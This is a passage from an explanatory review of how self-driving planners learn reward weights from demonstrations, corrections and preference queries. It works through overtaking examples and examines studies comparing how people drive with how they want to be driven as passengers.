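for any weights whose sizes add up to no more than 1. The planner can therefore do about as well as the driver, by the driver's own standards, without anyone knowing what those standards are.

Their algorithm looks for such a match as follows:

1. Start with an arbitrary way of driving and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the human outscores every way of driving found so far by the largest margin.
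3. Stop if that margin is below ε.
4. Otherwise, compute the best way of driving under those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

An engineer can then inspect the collection and pick one, or the program can mix several to get closest to the driver's totals.

Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a simple highway simulator. The car travelled at a fixed 25 m/s, faster than all the other traffic, and could only choose a lane or drive off the road on either side. One of the two researchers demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes. The reward used 15 features, five for the car's lateral position and ten for its distance from the nearest car in its lane. In this table, a positive weight means the learned reward favours collisions.

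| Demonstrated style | Time in collision, human | Time in collision, learned | Learned weight on collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

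The method reproduced dangerous styles as readily as safe ones because it treats whatever the demonstrator does as the goal. The last row also shows why the individual weights should be interpreted carefully. That demonstrator was ignoring other cars, yet the learned reward function slightly rewards hitting them. Abbeel and Ng guarantee that the planner will perform nearly as well as the driver, but not that the method will recover the driver's weights.

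### Allowing for imperfect drivers

Some early methods assumed that the driver's demonstration was better than every alternative. Rosbach points out that real demonstrations often include imperfect behaviour, so there may be no sensible weights under which the driver's choice always scores highest.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this assumption with a probability model. In terms of cost, the probability that a driver takes a given trajectory is

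p(trajectory) = exp(−w·f) / Z

where f is the trajectory's list of features, w·f is its cost, and Z is the sum of exp(−w·f) over all the available trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Cheaper trajectories are more likely, but costly ones remain possible. Each extra unit of cost makes a trajectory about 2.7 times less likely.

The name comes from the principle behind the formula. Many probability distributions match the demonstrations' average features. The formula gives the one with the highest entropy, which adds the fewest assumptions beyond that match.

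Ziebart's group applied this approach to route choice. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008) describes a model that was trained on more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 taxi drivers and predicted their next turn, route and destination. The same formula works for trajectories lasting a few seconds.

To fit the weights, a program makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. The direction in which to change the weights turns out to be simple:

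change in weights = step size × (expected features − demonstrated features)

The expected features are the features' averages under the model's current probabilities. If the driver accepts more discomfort than the model predicts, the weight on discomfort is too high, and the update lowers it.

### One update in the overtaking example

Suppose the planner starts with the balanced weights (1, 1, 1), and the recorded driver overtakes briskly (C). The costs of A, B and C are 10, 8 and 12, so the model gives them probabilities of 11.7, 86.7 and 1.6 per cent. The expected time lost is therefore

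0.117 × 8 + 0.867 × 3 + 0.016 × 1 = 3.55

The same calculation gives 2.81 for discomfort and 1.93 for closeness. Subtracting C's features, (1, 6, 5), from the calculated values gives (2.55, −3.19, −3.07). With a step size of 0.2, the new weights are (1.51, 0.36, 0.39).

| Option | Cost before | Probability before | Cost after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay behind | 10 | 11.7% | 12.84 | 0.1% |
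| B, overtake gently | **8** | 86.7% | 6.39 | 31.5% |
| C, overtake briskly | 12 | 1.6% | **5.62** | 68.4% |

After a single update, the planner chooses C, the brisk overtake, as the driver did. But suppose this driver has balanced weights as a passenger, and so would prefer the gentle overtake. The planner started with exactly those weights, so its regret for this passenger was zero. The update correctly learned from the driver's choice, but it made the ride worse for the same person as a passenger, raising the regret to 4.

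More updates from the same recording would make the weights less sensible. The model still gives B some probability, so each update lowers the weight on discomfort a little further. By the seventh update, the weight is below zero, so the planner would reward discomfort. Engineers can prevent this by ruling out negative weights, penalising large changes or using demonstrations from many different scenes.

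Doubling all the weights does not change which trajectory a planner chooses, but it does change the probabilities used in learning. In the example, weights of (2, 2, 2) would raise the probability of B from 87 to 98 per cent. The overall size of the learned weights therefore reflects how consistently the driver picks the best-scoring option, as well as what the driver cares about.

### Learning from real trajectories

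The overtaking example has three trajectories, but a real car can follow infinitely many, which makes Z and the expected features hard to compute. *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration* (Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard, 2015) approximates the average features over all trajectories with the features of the single best one.

In their approach, the user demonstrates a style by driving the car, and the program describes each trajectory with nine features, including acceleration, jerk and distance to other vehicles. The weights are then fitted in a loop:

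1. Compute the features of the recorded trajectories and average them.
2. Choose initial weights.
3. For each recording, find the lowest-cost trajectory from the same starting point under the current weights.
4. Average the features of these computed trajectories and treat the result as the expected features.
5. Update the weights by the expected features minus the demonstrated ones.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the two averages agree.

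In the overtaking example, the best trajectory under balanced weights is B, so the expected features become (3, 3, 2) and the difference is (2, −3, −3). A step of 0.2 gives weights of (1.4, 0.4, 0.4), close to those from the full calculation. The planner now chooses C. The two sets of features match, so learning stops before any weight turns negative.

The approximation works poorly when the driver is inconsistent. If the driver overtakes gently half the time and briskly the other half, the demonstrated average is (2, 4.5, 3.5), which matches neither option. If learning starts from balanced weights and uses the same step size, the weights end up alternating between (1.2, 0.7, 0.7), where the planner picks B, and (1.4, 0.4, 0.4), where it picks C. Smaller steps would reduce the jumps, and averaging over many different scenes would make them less likely.

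Kuderer and colleagues reported that they could reproduce different driving styles using data from real drivers. Their method represents trajectories as splines, smooth curves made of joined polynomials, and needs features that change smoothly as the curve changes. Rosbach considers the method suitable for highways but hard to extend to complex road layouts, where such features are difficult to design.

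### Learned weights against an expert's

Rosbach and colleagues compared learned weights with weights a motion-planning expert had tuned by hand. The Volkswagen planner generates about 4,000 trajectories in each planning cycle, so they computed the expected features by averaging over these trajectories instead of using only the best one.

The researchers recorded a person driving a prototype car on straight and curvy roads, then replayed the recordings through the planner. After each planning cycle, they moved the simulated car back to where the human had been. The human's exact path was rarely among the planner's candidates, so they used the closest candidate as the demonstration. If no candidate was close enough, they left that cycle out of the training.

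The reward had 12 features. Seven described the car's motion, including acceleration, jerk and the gap between its actual and target speed. Others related to the road, such as the distance to the lane centre and the kerb. Rosbach and colleagues trained four sets of weights, two for each type of road, with one starting from random weights and the other from expert-tuned weights. They then measured how far the planner's chosen trajectory was from a human drive on separate test segments.

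| Road | Starting weights | Reduction in mean distance from the human drive |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | Random | 73% |
| Straight | Expert-tuned | 22% |
| Curvy | Random | 43% |
| Curvy | Expert-tuned | 4% |

The large reductions from random weights show that the method can learn without an expert's starting point. Starting from expert-tuned weights is a better test of whether the method improves on hand tuning, and in that test the gain on curvy roads was small. Learning also made the distance more consistent from one planning cycle to the next.

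Part of the improvement may come from the program learning separate weights for straight and curvy roads, while the expert had tuned one set for general driving. Rosbach's thesis also presents the result as a comparison between situation-specific tuning and a single hand-tuned reward. An expert who tuned weights for each road type separately might have narrowed the gap.

Similarity to a human drive is also an imperfect measure of comfort. A car that moved 2 centimetres ahead of and then behind the human's position once a second, in a smooth oscillation, would be almost exactly where the human was, but its jerk would peak at about 5 m/s³, above the 4.13 m/s³ limit in nuPlan's comfort test. A planner that penalises jerk is unlikely to drive like this, but if it did, the distance measure would barely change.

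Rosbach and colleagues did not ask passengers to judge the rides. They also recorded only static scenes and switched off the car's detection of other road users, so their results cannot show how well the method learns the weight on closeness to other vehicles, which matters a lot when overtaking.

### From weights to a learned scorer

Recent planners have applied IRL to far more data. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) presented DriveIRL as the first learning-based planner to drive a car in dense city traffic using IRL. TreeIRL is its successor at Motional, the company that created nuPlan.

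TreeIRL chooses a trajectory in two stages. It first runs a tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions and concentrates on the promising ones. The search uses a weighted sum with hand-set weights, including 10 for collisions, 10 for clearance and 0.05 for jerk. It produces 100 candidate trajectories, and a neural network trained on 1,360 hours of expert human driving picks the most human-like one.

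The network learns with the same exponential formula as maximum-entropy IRL. In each training scene, the candidate nearest to the human's trajectory counts as the correct choice, and training raises its probability. The network gives each candidate a single score, with no separate weight on comfort or distance for an engineer to read and adjust.

Engineers still decide what matters. Tomov and colleagues counted errors in speed five times as heavily as before when measuring which candidate was nearest to the human driver's trajectory, because this improved comfort and how the car followed others. They also counted later parts of the trajectory less, partly because a human driver may have reacted to something nobody could have predicted at the start, such as a light turning green.

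Four planners were tested on public roads in Las Vegas, with a safety driver and a test engineer on board. The tests covered lane following and speed control, with no overtaking. The figures in this table are miles per event, so higher is better.

| Planner | Miles driven | Safety takeovers | Reported discomfort | Reported jerky driving | Measured brake taps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search alone | 115.8 | 7.68 | 1.40 | 2.83 | 1.08 |
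| DriveIRL | 64.3 | 1.43 | 1.74 | 6.43 | 0.43 |
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 87.9 | 6.76 | 1.05 | 2.20 | 1.03 |
| TreeIRL | 268.4 | **17.89** | **2.42** | **13.42** | **1.11** |

TreeIRL adds a learned scorer to a tree search, and the test team reported jerky driving less than a quarter as often with the scorer as without it. The car's own measurements are less clear. Brake taps, which are sudden increases in braking, were almost as frequent with the scorer, but a classifier for mild uncomfortable braking detected it only about half as often.

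Tomov and colleagues say TreeIRL is about 100 times safer than DriveIRL. That is consistent with the rate of takeovers to avoid hitting the car in front, which happened every 2.57 miles with DriveIRL and never with TreeIRL. But the rate of safety takeovers of all kinds improved only by a factor of about 12.

Safety drivers sometimes took over when a later simulation showed there would have been no collision. Tomov and colleagues think takeovers better reflect how safe a passenger feels, and call the passenger's experience "in some sense" the ultimate yardstick. But safety drivers are trained to watch for mistakes and can intervene at any moment, so they may notice different things than a passenger who is reading or talking.

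Other recent work uses IRL to learn about individuals. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes a 2023 planner that infers a personalised cost function and a 2025 system that refines its safety constraints based on when the user takes over. *SocialTraj* (2025) uses maximum-entropy IRL to estimate how each of the other drivers balances their own interests against those of others, and uses this to predict where that driver's vehicle will go.

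### Many rewards explain the same driving

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls inverse reinforcement learning "inherently ill-posed", because different rewards can lead to the same best behaviour. In the extreme case, an all-zero reward makes every trajectory equally good, so it is consistent with any driving.

In the overtaking example, if a driver has a weight of 1 on time and equal weights on discomfort and closeness, and overtakes gently, the equal weights could each be anywhere from 1/3 to 5/3. A recording of the same driver in another scene can narrow this range. If the driver also overtakes the faster truck gently, the equal weights must be below 2/3.

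More recordings help less when two features tend to rise together. Discomfort and closeness both increase from A to B to C, so it is hard to tell which one a driver dislikes. Weights of (1, 0.6, 0) and (1, 0, 0.6) both lead to the brisk overtake, although the first driver does not care about closeness and the second does not care about discomfort. If the car had to choose between a sharp swerve and a narrow gap, the first driver would want the gap and the second would want the swerve. Recordings can distinguish these drivers only if they include scenes where the two features conflict.

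Maximum-entropy IRL deals with the ambiguity by choosing the model with the fewest extra assumptions. This gives engineers a consistent way to pick an explanation of the driver's behavior, but the one they pick may not be the true one. That uncertainty matters little if the planner only has to imitate the driver on similar roads, but it matters more if an engineer wants to use the weights somewhere new or make the ride gentler by changing only the weight on discomfort.

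Features missing from the reward cause a related problem. A driver might keep back from a truck to see past it, but if visibility is not a feature, the program may learn a penalty for closeness instead. Abbeel and Ng show that when the features leave out part of the driver's true reward, performance falls in proportion to the size of the missing part. Their result does not identify which of the remaining weights will be distorted.

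The data also contain mistakes. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes real driving data as "inherently noisy and imperfect", and its model can tolerate occasional errors but cannot identify habitual ones. A driver who regularly brakes late because they misjudge distances produces the same recordings as one who likes braking late. Likewise, someone who meant to overtake gently but misjudged the truck's speed may drive option C, and the program will make the same update as if they had wanted it.

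### Whose driving to learn from

A program can learn from an expert, from many ordinary drivers or from the car's owner, and each gives it a different target. An expert's recordings may contain fewer mistakes, and a company can collect a lot of them, as Motional did for TreeIRL. But experts drive as their training and employer require, so their recordings are better evidence of what skilled driving looks like than of how a particular passenger would trade comfort against time.

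Recordings from a large group of drivers cover more situations, but one set of weights may not describe anyone in the group. Suppose half the drivers stay behind the truck (A) and half overtake briskly (C). Their average features are (4.5, 3.5, 3), while the gentle overtake (B) has (3, 3, 2), which is better on every feature. No set of positive weights can make both A and C more likely than B. If the weights cannot be negative, maximum-entropy IRL fits best with all three set to zero, although everyone in the group has clear preferences. Grouping drivers by style before learning would avoid this, but someone would then have to decide which group a passenger belongs to.

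The owner's driving, which Kuderer and colleagues use, is the most personal of these sources. It also includes the owner's errors and habits, and there may be too little of it to show how the owner behaves in rare situations. Using it as the target assumes that people want to be driven the way they drive, but many may prefer a gentler style when they are passengers.

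## How people drive and how they want to be driven

Researchers still assume that people want to be driven the way they drive. *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) relies on this assumption in its method for adjusting how aggressively a car drives. Others have tested the assumption by giving people a ride that replayed their own driving, without telling them whose driving it was.

### Riding with a disguised copy of oneself

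Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, recruited 15 students, most of them aged 18 to 24, for two sessions in a simple driving simulator with a projection screen, a steering wheel and pedals. In the first session, the students drove a 9.6-mile route. In the second, on a later date, they rode as passengers while a simulated self-driving car performed four tasks from that route:

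1. Change lane when the car ahead slows down, then merge back.
2. Do the same while another car approaches fast in the new lane, then merge back into a steady stream of traffic.
3. Stop at a red light, then turn left on green.
4. Turn right on green without stopping.

The students rode through each task once in each of four driving styles, in random order: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another participant's. The researchers had recorded demonstrations to produce the aggressive and defensive styles.

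In pilot runs, some people recognised their own driving by its quirks, such as stopping too early because the simulator's brake was stiff. Basu and colleagues therefore adjusted the brake and steering, smoothed some of the sideways wobble on the expressway, and changed the scenery and the look of the other cars. They also avoided the phrase "driving style" throughout.

After each task, the students rated every style on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, similarity to their own driving and how much they would like it for everyday use. The style a student rated highest for everyday use counted as their preferred one.

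### The defensiveness score

Basu and colleagues gave each driving style a defensiveness score so that they could compare a person's preferred style with that person's own. For each task, they measured two to five features, such as the distance to the car ahead, the distance from the junction when braking began, and the top speed in the turn. They reversed the sign of features such as speed, where a lower value is more defensive, and normalised every feature across participants so that they could combine metres and seconds. They then averaged the features to get the score for that task. Averaged over all four tasks, 13 of the 15 students scored between the aggressive car and the defensive one.

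This score is also a weighted sum of features, with equal weights. Someone who follows at an unusually long distance but turns unusually fast can score the same as someone who is average on both, although the two rides would feel different. The score can therefore show that people chose a more defensive style overall, but not which part of it they liked.

### What the students preferred

The students preferred driving styles more defensive than their own (p = .0121, the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real preference either way). Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one task.

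On each task, 80 to 93 per cent of the students preferred the style they believed was closest to their own. Defensiveness scores for the preferred and perceived styles correlated at .86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But on each task, 46 to 67 per cent of students failed to identify their own driving, and scores for the perceived and actual styles correlated at only .40. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive.

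In the overtaking example, such a person overtakes the truck briskly, believes they overtake gently, and wants a gentle overtake as a passenger. The engineer would get a better idea of the ride they want by asking them how they drive than by using the recordings.

### How much the experiment supports

The p-value suggests more certainty than 15 people can provide. The statistical test counted each student's four tasks as separate data points, and when a student rated two styles equally highly, it counted both. Its reported degrees of freedom imply about 61 pairs of scores. Four answers from one person usually contain less information than one answer each from four people. In the worst case, where a student's four answers are worth no more than one, the test statistic would shrink from 2.58 to

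2.58 × √(15/61) ≈ 1.28

which corresponds to a p-value of about .2. The students' preferences did vary between tasks, so the worst case is too pessimistic, but the evidence is probably weaker than .0121 implies.

The difference was significant only in Tasks 2 and 3. In Task 1, the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving. The options help explain this. The defensive car scored about 1.3 in Task 2 and 0.7 to 0.8 in Tasks 3 and 4, but −0.2 in Task 1. Normalising should put the average student near zero, so the car labelled defensive in Task 1 was slightly more aggressive than the average student. Many students preferred it anyway, and some disliked how much room they had left in their own recording. One said the car had left more space than they would have.

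The students may therefore have liked the way the defensive demonstration was driven, regardless of how defensive it was compared with their own driving. Whoever recorded it may have handled the simulator better than the students, who had practised for five to ten minutes.

The students' own driving was also fairly popular. Six of the 15 had it among their favourites in every task. Someone choosing one of four styles at random in each task would have only a 1 in 256 chance of picking their own every time. Tied favourites raise that chance, but it would still be small.

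The correlation of .86 has more than one explanation. People may prefer a style because it seems like their own, or they may assume that a ride they enjoyed matches their own style because they think they drive well. The students gave both ratings in the same interview, so either could have influenced the other. They also had only four styles to choose from, so naming the same one twice counted as perfect agreement, even if the person would have liked something a little different. Researchers could separate the first two explanations by telling some riders that a stranger's driving is their own.

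The simulator could have biased the result in either direction. Because it did not move, the students never felt hard braking, which may have made the aggressive style seem more acceptable. But Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) note in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* that people in simulators without motion tend to drive too fast and accelerate too hard. If the students did so in the first session, the recordings exaggerated the difference between how they drive and how they want to be driven.

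### When passengers can feel the motion

Haselberger and colleagues ran an experiment in Germany using a full car cabin on a moving platform. Participants first steered along a five-kilometre country road with more than 30 bends and four oncoming trucks, while the researchers secretly recorded their path. The participants then rode along the same road as passengers in four driving styles, in clear weather and in rain.

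One style replayed each participant's own path, and another kept to the centre of the lane. A passive style accelerated gently and moved about 22 centimetres away from oncoming trucks. A sporty style cut corners and allowed harder cornering. The researchers based the last three styles on measurements of real drivers, using the average for lane-centred, the 15th percentile for passive and the 85th percentile for sporty.

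Of the 42 participants, 32 finished. The table shows their average ratings on a ten-point scale, where higher is better.

| Rating | Passive | Lane-centred | Own recording | Sporty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | **8.40** | 7.92 | 7.06 | 5.80 |
| Lack of stress | **8.62** | 7.79 | 7.05 | 5.60 |
| Predictability | **8.44** | 7.87 | 7.63 | 6.64 |
| Satisfaction | **8.34** | 7.94 | 6.96 | 5.73 |

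The passive style scored significantly higher than the participants' own driving on all four measures. This is firmer evidence than the students' choices because it comes from twice as many people, and they could feel the motion. Opinions of the participants' recorded driving varied more than those of the passive style, so some participants may have been happy with how they drove.

Afterwards, only 18 per cent of participants said they had clearly recognised the replay of their own driving, and 23 per cent saw no similarity at all. Only 15 per cent clearly noticed differences in how the styles responded to oncoming traffic, which was what made the passive style different. But when a truck approached, participants felt significantly less relaxed with the other three styles, while their ratings hardly changed with the passive style, so passengers can apparently care about a feature without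 being able to name it.

The recording captured only part of each person's style, because the car controlled the speed while they steered. The passive style had its own speed profile and slowed more in bends, so participants may have rated their own recording lower for a speed they had not chosen. The recording also included any steering errors they made in an unfamiliar simulator. These errors may be why participants found even the lane-centred style, which did not react to oncoming trucks, significantly more reliable than their own driving.

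### Natural and comfortable are different

A similar question is whether a car should drive like a person at all. Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, tested 24 people in a motion simulator at the University of Leeds. Participants rode a five-mile route as driven by two recorded human drivers, one defensive and one aggressive, and by a controller built with machine learning. They rated each style for comfort on one day and, on another, for naturalness, defined as how close it was to their own driving.

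Participants found the defensive recording the most comfortable. During the drive, the odds of a high comfort rating were four times as high for the defensive recording as for the aggressive one, and seven times as high as for the learned controller. Participants also found both human drivers more natural than the controller.

The most useful result for choosing weights comes from the 11 participants who scored highest on a thrill-seeking questionnaire. They found the aggressive recording about as natural as the defensive one but the defensive one more comfortable, so they could recognise a style as close to their own and still prefer to ride with another.

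The comparison between human and machine driving is less conclusive. Peng and colleagues trained the controller on data from only ten people and tuned part of it by hand, so its low ratings may reflect poor driving more than a lack of human likeness. Each human style also came from a single driver. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work in which people rated a rigid controller that always followed the lane centre above human-like ones, much as Haselberger's participants did. They also describe a study by Oliveira and colleagues of a slow automated pod at a junction. Passengers trusted it equally whether it edged forward cautiously, as a person might, or crossed as if it already had information that the road was clear.

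### Surveys and the role of trust

Surveys can reach more people than simulator studies and let them state how far the car should depart from their own driving. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (2021) describes Craig and Nojoumian's survey of 352 people. Its 46 questions covered how respondents drove and how they would expect a self-driving car to drive, including its speed, following distance and overtaking. Most wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving. Those who trusted or somewhat trusted artificial intelligence and self-driving cars wanted a car that matched their own driving.

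Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, found a similar pattern for speed. They asked 103 French speakers to imagine journeys on different roads, in different weather and traffic, in a car that drives itself but may ask them to take over. For each journey, participants gave the speed they would drive and the speed they would want the car to drive. In clear weather, they said they would drive at an average of 128 km/h on the motorway, 83 on secondary roads and 49 in town. They wanted the car to drive about 3 km/h slower on each type of road, and the difference was similar in rain.

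Trust accounted for part of the variation between people:

preferred car speed − own speed = −9.83 + 2.01 × trust

At the lowest level of trust (1 on a scale of 1 to 5), people wanted the car to drive 7.8 km/h slower than they would drive themselves. At the highest level, the difference was only 0.2 km/h. But trust explained just 15 per cent of the variation, so people with the same level of trust still differed a lot.

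*Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Sajednia, Akash and colleagues, 2022) also found that trust is an important factor in which driving style people prefer. Participants in this simulator study supervised a system that steered and controlled the speed, and their preferences also depended on the traffic situation.

Both surveys compare how people want to be driven with how they say they drive. Many of Basu's students could not recognise their own driving, so a car that drives the way a trusting person says they drive may not match how they actually drive.

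The size of the difference matters as much as its direction. Suppose someone overtakes the truck with the brisk weights (1, 0.3, 0.3) when driving but wants (1, 0.35, 0.35) as a passenger. As a passenger, they would prefer the gentle overtake, with a cost of 4.75, to the brisk one, at 4.85. A planner with their driving weights would choose the brisk one, but the regret would be only 0.1, compared with 4 for a passenger with balanced weights. If most people want a car to drive only slightly more gently than they do, copying their driving would usually do little harm, but it would serve people with low trust badly.

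Some people also want qualities in a car that they lack themselves. Newman's *What humans want, in an automated vehicle* describes a University of Michigan study in which more than 440 drivers watched videos filmed from the front seat of an automated car. The car drove normally or aggressively, in sun or snow. Participants felt safer when the car seemed agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable, even if they scored low on those traits themselves. But they were watching a screen, and feeling safe is only one of the things a passenger weighs against travel time.

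### What changes in the passenger seat

Several differences between driving and riding could explain why people want a gentler style as passengers. The first is control. Basu and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Horswill and McKenna, which found that people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control. A driver who feels uneasy can slow down at once, so driving close to their limit is less risky for them. A passenger cannot slow the car directly, so they may want a larger safety margin.

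In a simulator study, *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers' lane changing*, participants preferred the more automated of two systems, although its lane changes were quite different from their own. They apparently liked not having to intervene. Because they were judging whole systems, their preference is weak evidence about which lane changes they would have chosen if both systems had required equally little intervention.

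A second difference is that drivers know when they are about to brake or turn and can brace themselves, while passengers have to guess from the road and the car's movements. Haselberger's participants found the passive style more predictable than a replay of their own steering, even though they had chosen that path themselves. Haselberger and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of 42 people on real German motorways, which found that people perceive the same kind of motion as more demanding when the car is driving than when they are.

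Anticipation affects motion sickness too. Passengers are more likely than drivers to feel carsick, especially if they read or look at a phone, and being free to do so is one of the main attractions of a self-driving car. A passenger who wants to read may therefore put a much higher weight on acceleration and jerk than the same person would at the wheel. Simulator studies can understate this. All ten people who dropped out of Haselberger's study did so because of motion sickness, so the averages leave out people who may have had the most reason to want a gentle ride. They had both driven and ridden in a simulator, so being a passenger may not have been the cause.

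Someone who trusts the car has less need to be able to intervene. If trust grows with experience, people may come to accept a faster style, and Haselberger and colleagues expect this could happen as self-driving cars become common. The evidence is indirect. Both surveys compared different people at one time, and those who already trusted automation may have differed from the rest in other ways. Most of the rides in the experiments lasted minutes, and no participant had time to become a regular passenger.

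### Complaints from robotaxi riders

Regular users of self-driving taxis might show what happens once the novelty has worn off. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 riders in China in late 2025 and took 22 rides themselves. The riders were 19 to 29 years old and had taken anywhere from one ride to more than a hundred. Most had used Apollo Go, Baidu's service.

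Many riders found the driving too cautious. They described cars that kept giving way and let other drivers cut in, and one rider would not choose a robotaxi when in a hurry. Another complained about a one-kilometre detour to make a legal U-turn where a human taxi driver would have just turned. But others felt safer than with a human driver because the cars were careful and obeyed the law.

These complaints are compatible with the simulator results. A real robotaxi may be more cautious than any style in the experiments, so someone who wants a car to drive slightly more gently than they do can still find the robotaxi too timid. Deng and He also did not set out to compare the cars with the riders' own driving. They recruited partly through social media, and low fares had drawn many people to the service, so we cannot tell from the interviews how common each opinion is.

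One complaint shows a problem with the scale from aggressive to defensive. A rider in Wuhan said the car followed the rules so strictly that it kept braking hard when others changed lanes or overtook. In a simulator with scripted traffic, a defensive car can keep long gaps and still brake gently, but in dense traffic other drivers tend to move into a long gap, and the car then has to brake. Making the whole style more defensive could therefore worsen the ride for a passenger who wants it smooth. That passenger might be better off with a slightly shorter gap, so a planner needs separate weights for closeness and discomfort.

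Driving slowly can also alarm people. On one ride, Deng noticed the car moving abnormally slowly, panicked and could not find an emergency button. Deng reached customer service through the screen, and a remote operator eventually stopped the car, but nobody explained what had happened. Unlike the gentle driving in the simulators, this slowness was unpredictable, and Deng could do little about it.

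### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in what they treated as a person's own driving and in what they offered instead.

| Study | People and setting | Own driving | Alternatives | Preferred on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | 15, simulator without motion | Smoothed recording | Recordings of three other drives | More defensive |
| Haselberger and colleagues | 32, simulator with motion | Recorded steering | Three controllers | Passive |
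| Peng and colleagues | 24, simulator with motion | Rating of naturalness | Two recordings and a controller | Defensive |
| Delmas and colleagues | 103, online | Stated speed | Any speed | About 3 km/h slower |
| Florida Atlantic University | 352, survey | Answers about driving | Answers about the car | Less aggressive |

The students in Basu's study usually preferred the driving style they thought was their own, while most people in the surveys wanted something gentler than the driving they described. The range of options may explain this apparent conflict. A survey respondent can ask for a small change, such as 125 km/h instead of 128, but someone choosing between four recordings cannot, so the style that seems most like their own may also be the closest available to what they want.

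Other studies have found that people do prefer their own style. Delmas and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Griesche and colleagues in which the car drove participants along the right-hand lane of a motorway. Participants preferred their own style of overtaking to artificial alternatives, especially when another car was approaching in the left lane at 160 km/h. If the artificial styles handled that situation badly, participants may have chosen their own simply because it was competent. Haselberger's passive style was also artificial, but it was based on measurements of human drivers and reacted to traffic.

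*Driving Like Yourself* (2026) presents a system that imitates individual drivers. In a study of 50 people, 76 per cent preferred the personalised system to a baseline on one route and 72 per cent did on another. Participants could choose only between those two options, not a gentler version of the personalised style, so the study does not show that passengers want an exact copy of their own driving.

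Age can reverse the usual preference for a car that drives more gently than its owner. Peng and colleagues summarise a 2018 study by Hartwich and colleagues in which drivers aged 25 to 35 preferred a replay of their own driving, while those aged 65 to 84 preferred the younger group's faster driving. Delmas and colleagues describe the older participants' manual driving as affected by age. Older people may drive slowly because their reactions are slower, and a car that drives for them removes that reason. Both groups preferred the younger drivers' style, so those drivers' skill could explain the result just as well as familiarity does. The result is also a reason not to correct demonstrations with a fixed rule, such as making every car drive 10 per cent more gently than its owner.

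Because these results conflict, personalisation could still be useful. Most of the direct comparisons suggest starting with a style gentler than the passenger's own, but they do not establish how much gentler, and some people want a car that drives as they do or faster. A stronger test would record each person's driving on real roads, smooth it, and have them ride for weeks with each of several versions that differ in gentleness. It would also vary following distance, cornering speed and braking separately, so that engineers could tell which weights to change.

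### Learning from corrections

A system can learn from the corrections someone makes while the car is driving, instead of starting with how they drive without it. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues tested this at Porsche with 43 people who regularly used driver assistance (*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, 2026). Participants drove the same simulated route several times while the system controlled the speed. They could override it with the pedals or change its set speed.

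Even a correction does not show exactly what the person wants. In earlier recordings from real roads, one driver pressed the accelerator four times while the car slowed for two lower speed limits. The driver explained afterward that they had wanted the car to slow down later and more smoothly, but copying the pedal presses would have made it surge four times.

Schwager and colleagues' system extends each pedal correction back along the road by up to three seconds of travel, because people react late. People also tend to overreact, so the system averages the corrected speed with the car's original speed, then smooths the result. If the planned speed for a stretch was 50 km/h and the driver pushed it to 60, the car would use about 55 on the next drive. The driver can correct it again if that is still too slow.

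Satisfaction was significantly higher than with the unadapted system, and participants intervened less often. The comparison did not include a car that copied their manual driving, so it does not show which approach people would prefer. Participants also steered and could use the pedals at any time, so they had more control than a robotaxi passenger.

A passenger in a car without pedals cannot demonstrate a preference by driving, and so needs another way to express it. *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, Basu's doctoral dissertation, builds on the experiment with the 15 students and replaces demonstrations with questions about which of two trajectories a person prefers.

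## Weights learned from passengers' choices

People can often say which of two rides they prefer, even when a car would learn the wrong preferences from their own driving. In a preference query, a person picks one of two or more trajectories. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used such queries to learn weights for a simulated car. They note that people have trouble demonstrating some manoeuvres, such as aggressive ones, and giving trajectories numerical scores.

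### Updating on an answer

The passenger never states any weights. A program keeps track of the sets of weights the passenger might have and how probable each one is:

1. Give every possible set of weights a starting probability.
2. Show the passenger two trajectories and record which one they choose.
3. For each set of weights, calculate how likely a passenger with those weights would be to give that answer.
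4. Multiply each set's probability by that likelihood, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule.
5. Choose another pair of trajectories and repeat.

Step 3 needs a model of how people answer. The usual one assumes that they tend to pick the trajectory with the lower cost but sometimes make mistakes, mostly when the two are close:

P(B over C) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (cost of C − cost of B)))

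The rationality coefficient, β, sets how reliably the passenger picks the trajectory with the higher reward. At zero they pick either one with equal probability, and at very high values they almost always pick the one with the higher reward. Maximum-entropy IRL uses the same exponential form for a driver choosing among all the available trajectories.

Suppose the passenger behind the slow truck is equally likely to have brisk, balanced or cautious weights, and β is 1. The car first asks the passenger to choose between the gentle overtake (B) and the brisk one (C), then between B and staying behind (A). The passenger picks B both times.

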